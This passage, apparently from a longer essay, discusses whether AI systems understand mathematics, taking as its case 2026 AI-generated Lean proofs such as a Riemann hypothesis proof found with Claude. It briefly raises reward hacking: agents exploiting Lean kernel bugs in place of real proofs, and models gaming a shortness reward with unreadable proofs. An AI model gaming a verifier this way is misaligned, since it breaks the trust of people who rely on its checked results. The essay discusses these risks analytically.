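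One of their examples shows how hard such failures are to interpret. A model reads about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and must say what a character who finds the bag believes is inside. Older GPT models answered the standard version correctly. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, a model still answered that the character expected chocolate. He took such errors as evidence that these models have no grasp of other people's beliefs. Other researchers found that many of the errors disappeared when the text stated that people can see through a transparent bag. The models may have been able to represent beliefs, but they still had an important gap in their understanding of transparent bags.

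A middle position has become common. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they can use information appropriately across a range of tasks. The evidence is that they generalise systematically, learn from examples in a prompt and reason in several steps. Lin thinks they lack human-like understanding, which would require a body, lasting beliefs and experience. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably instead of whether it has a mind.

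This is close to the behavioural account, but with an explicit limit on scope, and it's a reasonable description of what RLVR produces in mathematics and code. However, calling the understanding "bounded" leaves open where the boundary lies, and a score doesn't show that. Go players would have said that KataGo's domain was Go until 2022, when adversarial programs were shown to beat it. Experiments on older language models found boundaries in equally unexpected places. "Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely one and only 13% of the time when it was unlikely, although the steps are the same for both. Reasoning models do much better at this, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

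Freeborn tries to explain why the same deep learning systems seem so capable and so limited. According to the "fractured understanding hypothesis", these systems often do understand parts of a subject, but their knowledge consists of many pieces that each work in their own area, with few general principles to connect them. Their internal variables also often don't match the natural ones. KataGo fits this description because it judges ordinary groups very well and ring-shaped ones badly. Freeborn works with cases such as geometry, algebra and games, where it is clear what the internal model should correspond to, and leaves language models for separate treatment. The hypothesis would have to predict where new failures will occur to be more than a description of known ones.

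## AI proofs in mathematics as a test case

Many doubts about a high score are doubts about the check, since the model may have guessed the answer, exploited a weak test or seen the solution during pretraining. These doubts hardly arise when a proof checker accepts a formal proof of a famous open problem, because there was no solution to copy and a guess would not pass. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026, so people can now argue about understanding in these cases without disputing the performance.

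### What Lean certifies

Proof checkers rely on a definition of proof that is about a hundred years old. Nesterov (2026) recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. For example, if A and "A implies B" are already on the list, B may be added. Checking such a list requires no insight, so a computer can do it.

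In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

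The statement someone enters in Lean can still differ from the one they meant, as with 16/64 = 1/4. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives another example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone enters it for "natural numbers" instead, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

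That mistake is easy to spot in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Lean code may also prove less than the headline result. By Xena's count, this was true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, though OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

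The kernel can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers therefore recommend running a proof through several independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its correctness. Some people worried that AI agents would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be a very serious form of reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

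### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems began solving some of the hardest open problems in mathematics around mid-May 2026, according to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In October OpenAI released hundreds of further results.

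The most famous of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, an error of about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 in this example.

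On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and there was no version for people to read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's attempts to get readable text out of Claude had produced over 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages, which would still take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

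Confirming the proof took about a day. The volunteers declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), a joint statement endorsed by the two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib. Misstating the hypothesis was not a problem, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a further check at the University of Waterloo covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

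Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them knew why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same theorems and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

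### What is known about the training

The public evidence doesn't establish that RLVR produced these results. The clearest case is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was trained by reinforcement learning with Lean's proof checks as the reward (Avigad 2026, *Mathematical Understanding*). Anthropic and OpenAI have published very little about how they trained their models, so outsiders can't tell whether Lean's checks were ever used as a reward for the systems behind the 2026 results, or how much of those systems' ability comes from pretraining.

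A proof checker can also help a model that never received a reward from one in training. A system that runs a checker such as Lean while it works can discard each invalid step and try again.

The human contribution varied as well. According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge's expertise played a major role over many rounds of work with Claude, although Alpöge says that Claude pulled ahead near the end. By contrast, almost all of the 377 results that OpenAI released on 6 October came from a simple prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof is, since a model and an expert produced that proof together.

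### Two questions about understanding

People who say that an AI proof "lacks understanding" may mean that the system doesn't understand the proof, or that the proof doesn't help people understand the theorem. An example from Avigad helps to separate the two. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². In fact, the product of two sums of two squares is always another one. One proof just multiplies out the brackets:

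(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

This proof is correct, but it doesn't explain the result. A second proof uses i, a square root of −1, to factor any sum a² + b² as (a + bi)(a − bi). The number −i is also a square root of −1 and follows the same arithmetic rules, so swapping i and −i throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. If (a + bi)(c + di) = e + fi, then (a − bi)(c − di) = e − fi. Multiplying these two equations together gives (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = e² + f². The second proof shows where the new squares come from, and the same idea is useful throughout number theory.

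Lean would accept both proofs, so a reward based on whether Lean accepts a proof would be the same for both. Such a reward does not in itself favour proofs that enlighten people.

The quality of a proof also doesn't show whether its author understood it. A program that printed every possible string of symbols and ran each through Lean would eventually print the second proof without understanding anything. A mathematician who deeply understood the same proof could write it as Lean code that nobody else could follow. So the unreadability of the Riemann proof is only weak evidence about whether Claude understood it.

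### Whether the system understands the proof

Avigad argues that mathematical understanding consists of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and can also discover the proof and others like it. Avigad cites Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, as well as whether each is correct. A theory of understanding can leave aside how the abilities are implemented, so students, neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians can all have them. (This is not a purely behavioural account, since the abilities are supposed to explain a person's success as well as describe it.)

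By this standard, finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is substantial evidence of understanding. Blind search could not have found it. If each of the 76,000 lines in the short version had involved a choice between just two plausible steps, there would be more than 10^22,000 combinations. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't identify which of many valid steps leads towards the goal. Something had to guide the search, and according to Avigad, understanding makes such a search manageable. The later shortening of the proof is also evidence, because mathematicians rework their proofs too once they see what matters in them.

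There are two good replies. Alpöge supplied some of the guidance for the original proof, and Sernau's team worked on the shortening. On Avigad's account, a team can understand something, but the team's understanding doesn't show which abilities belong to Claude.

The other reply is that a machine may have one ability without another, even if the two go together in people. Anyone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided could presumably explain the main idea to other number theorists in an hour. Claude produced tens of thousands of pages that Alpöge considered unfit to publish. Idrissi (2026) describes a similar weakness in everyday research in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. The models Idrissi uses can suggest approaches and find counterexamples, but when they write mathematics, they spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a passing phrase.

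Explaining a proof poorly doesn't prove a lack of understanding, since some excellent mathematicians are also bad at explaining. On Avigad's account, it is reasonable to say that the system understands a lot about how to construct the proof and has shown much less ability to explain it. People who think understanding requires consciousness will not accept that the system understands how to construct the proof.

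### Whether the proof gives people understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable and a source of insight. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and readers could then learn those ideas from the proof. Readers can also, in principle, check an intelligible proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. On this view, 17 million lines that nobody can follow do not serve the purpose of a proof.

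One could reply that this changes the definition, since Hilbert's doesn't mention a reader, but what people gain from the Lean code matters more than what the word "proof" means. Duede's own work suggests they gain a lot. Duede and Davey argue that an opaque AI system can give people a priori knowledge (knowledge by reasoning rather than observation) if a program that automates human proof-checking checks its output. If so, people do know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and "empty triumph" is too strong, although they lack the insight that would usually come with that knowledge.

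Long human proofs raise the same problem. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up well over 10,000 journal pages, and hardly anyone could survey all of it. Human proofs also contain gaps and mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. De Toffoli (2024) had already argued in *Proofs for a Price* that people are fallible checkers and need help. A Lean proof is more trustworthy in this respect than most published proofs.

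The comparison is fair for correctness but less fair for understanding. Each part of the classification had an author who understood it and could answer questions. Alpöge admitted to releasing the Riemann proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, so at first there may have been nobody to ask about large parts of the argument.

That could change quickly, because first proofs are often bad. Paolo Ruffini's 1799 proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree took 500 pages and had a gap. Most mathematicians ignored it, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that the most valuable work often comes when a result gets its "right proof rather than its first proof".

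AI can help with this work too. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI tools to write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, and by 22 November it had 265 pages. The guide is a serious start but is unfinished, because it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. It also takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. Number theorists are also studying the proof, and a Cambridge talk about it by Jack Thorne nearly overfilled the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

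Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an obscure proof may have a clearer equivalent, and that a good sign of clarity is that a proof is short given a shared library of definitions. The sums of two squares example fits this, since the second proof takes one line once the library contains the basic facts about i. But length can't fully account for clarity. Sernau's team also posted a "readable edition" of the Riemann proof, which is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one.

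Letovsky also sees the complaints about AI proofs as another case of people raising the standard whenever a machine succeeds. This may be true of people who once said that proving a great theorem would show that a machine understands mathematics. It is unfair to those who ask for insight, because they asked the same of earlier proofs. Avigad quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubts about its correctness played little part.

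Working mathematicians differ over how much the missing insight matters. Idrissi values explanations of why something is true more than solutions to famous problems. If an AI settled, without explanation, a question that had bothered Idrissi for years, Idrissi would be very interested but would not consider the work done. Yet Idrissi also thinks that just knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, which seems right. Many papers prove results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis holds, and a proof of the hypothesis makes those results theorems, whether or not anyone understands why it is true.

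*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), written before the Riemann proof, makes a more radical criticism. Bessis says one of their best theorems was easy to state and, with the right definitions, easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing concepts that made it simple. But mathematicians give credit mainly for hard theorems. That worked tolerably well while proving a hard theorem usually required new ideas, but AI may make it possible to prove hard theorems without them.

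RLVR has the same limitation, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a definition is good. The best reply to Bessis is that this problem may be partly technical. If good definitions make many proofs shorter, as Letovsky's idea implies, a program could measure how much a new definition shortens a library and use that as a reward. That reward would be another stand-in, though. The compact edition of the Riemann proof suggests how it could go wrong, since a model might learn to write very short proofs that people find harder to read.

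The concern is also practical. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that rushing it would probably cause lasting damage.

### Whether rewarded performance is narrow

The 2026 results are strong evidence that, within mathematics, a model trained on automatic checks can become good at problems unlike those it practised on, contrary to what sceptics often say. A model can't have practised on the solution to an open problem, and the solved problems come from many fields. The Riemann proof was not the only success of its kind. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's October results included two different proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

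The Riemann proof draws on a wide range of number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that it basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. This breadth fits the earlier evidence that training can produce new abilities by combining simpler ones, although nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that happened here. The proof is also strong evidence against the idea that such systems can only repeat familiar solutions.

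In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played in 2016 and which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is a reason not to read too much into such a success, but a similar blind spot would do less harm in formal mathematics. It would usually leave a theorem unproved, because Lean would reject a faulty proof.

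But this protection also makes the results a poor guide to how often a single answer is right. With a perfect verifier, one success in thousands of attempts is enough, and the failures don't have to be published. The results therefore show mainly what these systems can achieve with many attempts.

OpenAI's October releases provide some evidence on unchecked work. Around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Xena reports that a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, all without Lean code. That is less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without it, but the true error rate is probably higher, because a paper is retracted only after someone finds the mistake.

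The sharpest contrast is between tasks within mathematics. AI systems now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, but Idrissi sees little evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results should organise a paper. We would expect this pattern if training rewarded only correct proofs, but the pattern doesn't show that the reward caused it. Explaining a huge new proof is hard for anyone, and Idrissi's impressions come from one person's use of the models. If the next models explain their proofs as well as they find them, it will matter a great deal whether their developers rewarded explanation or the ability came from proving theorems alone.
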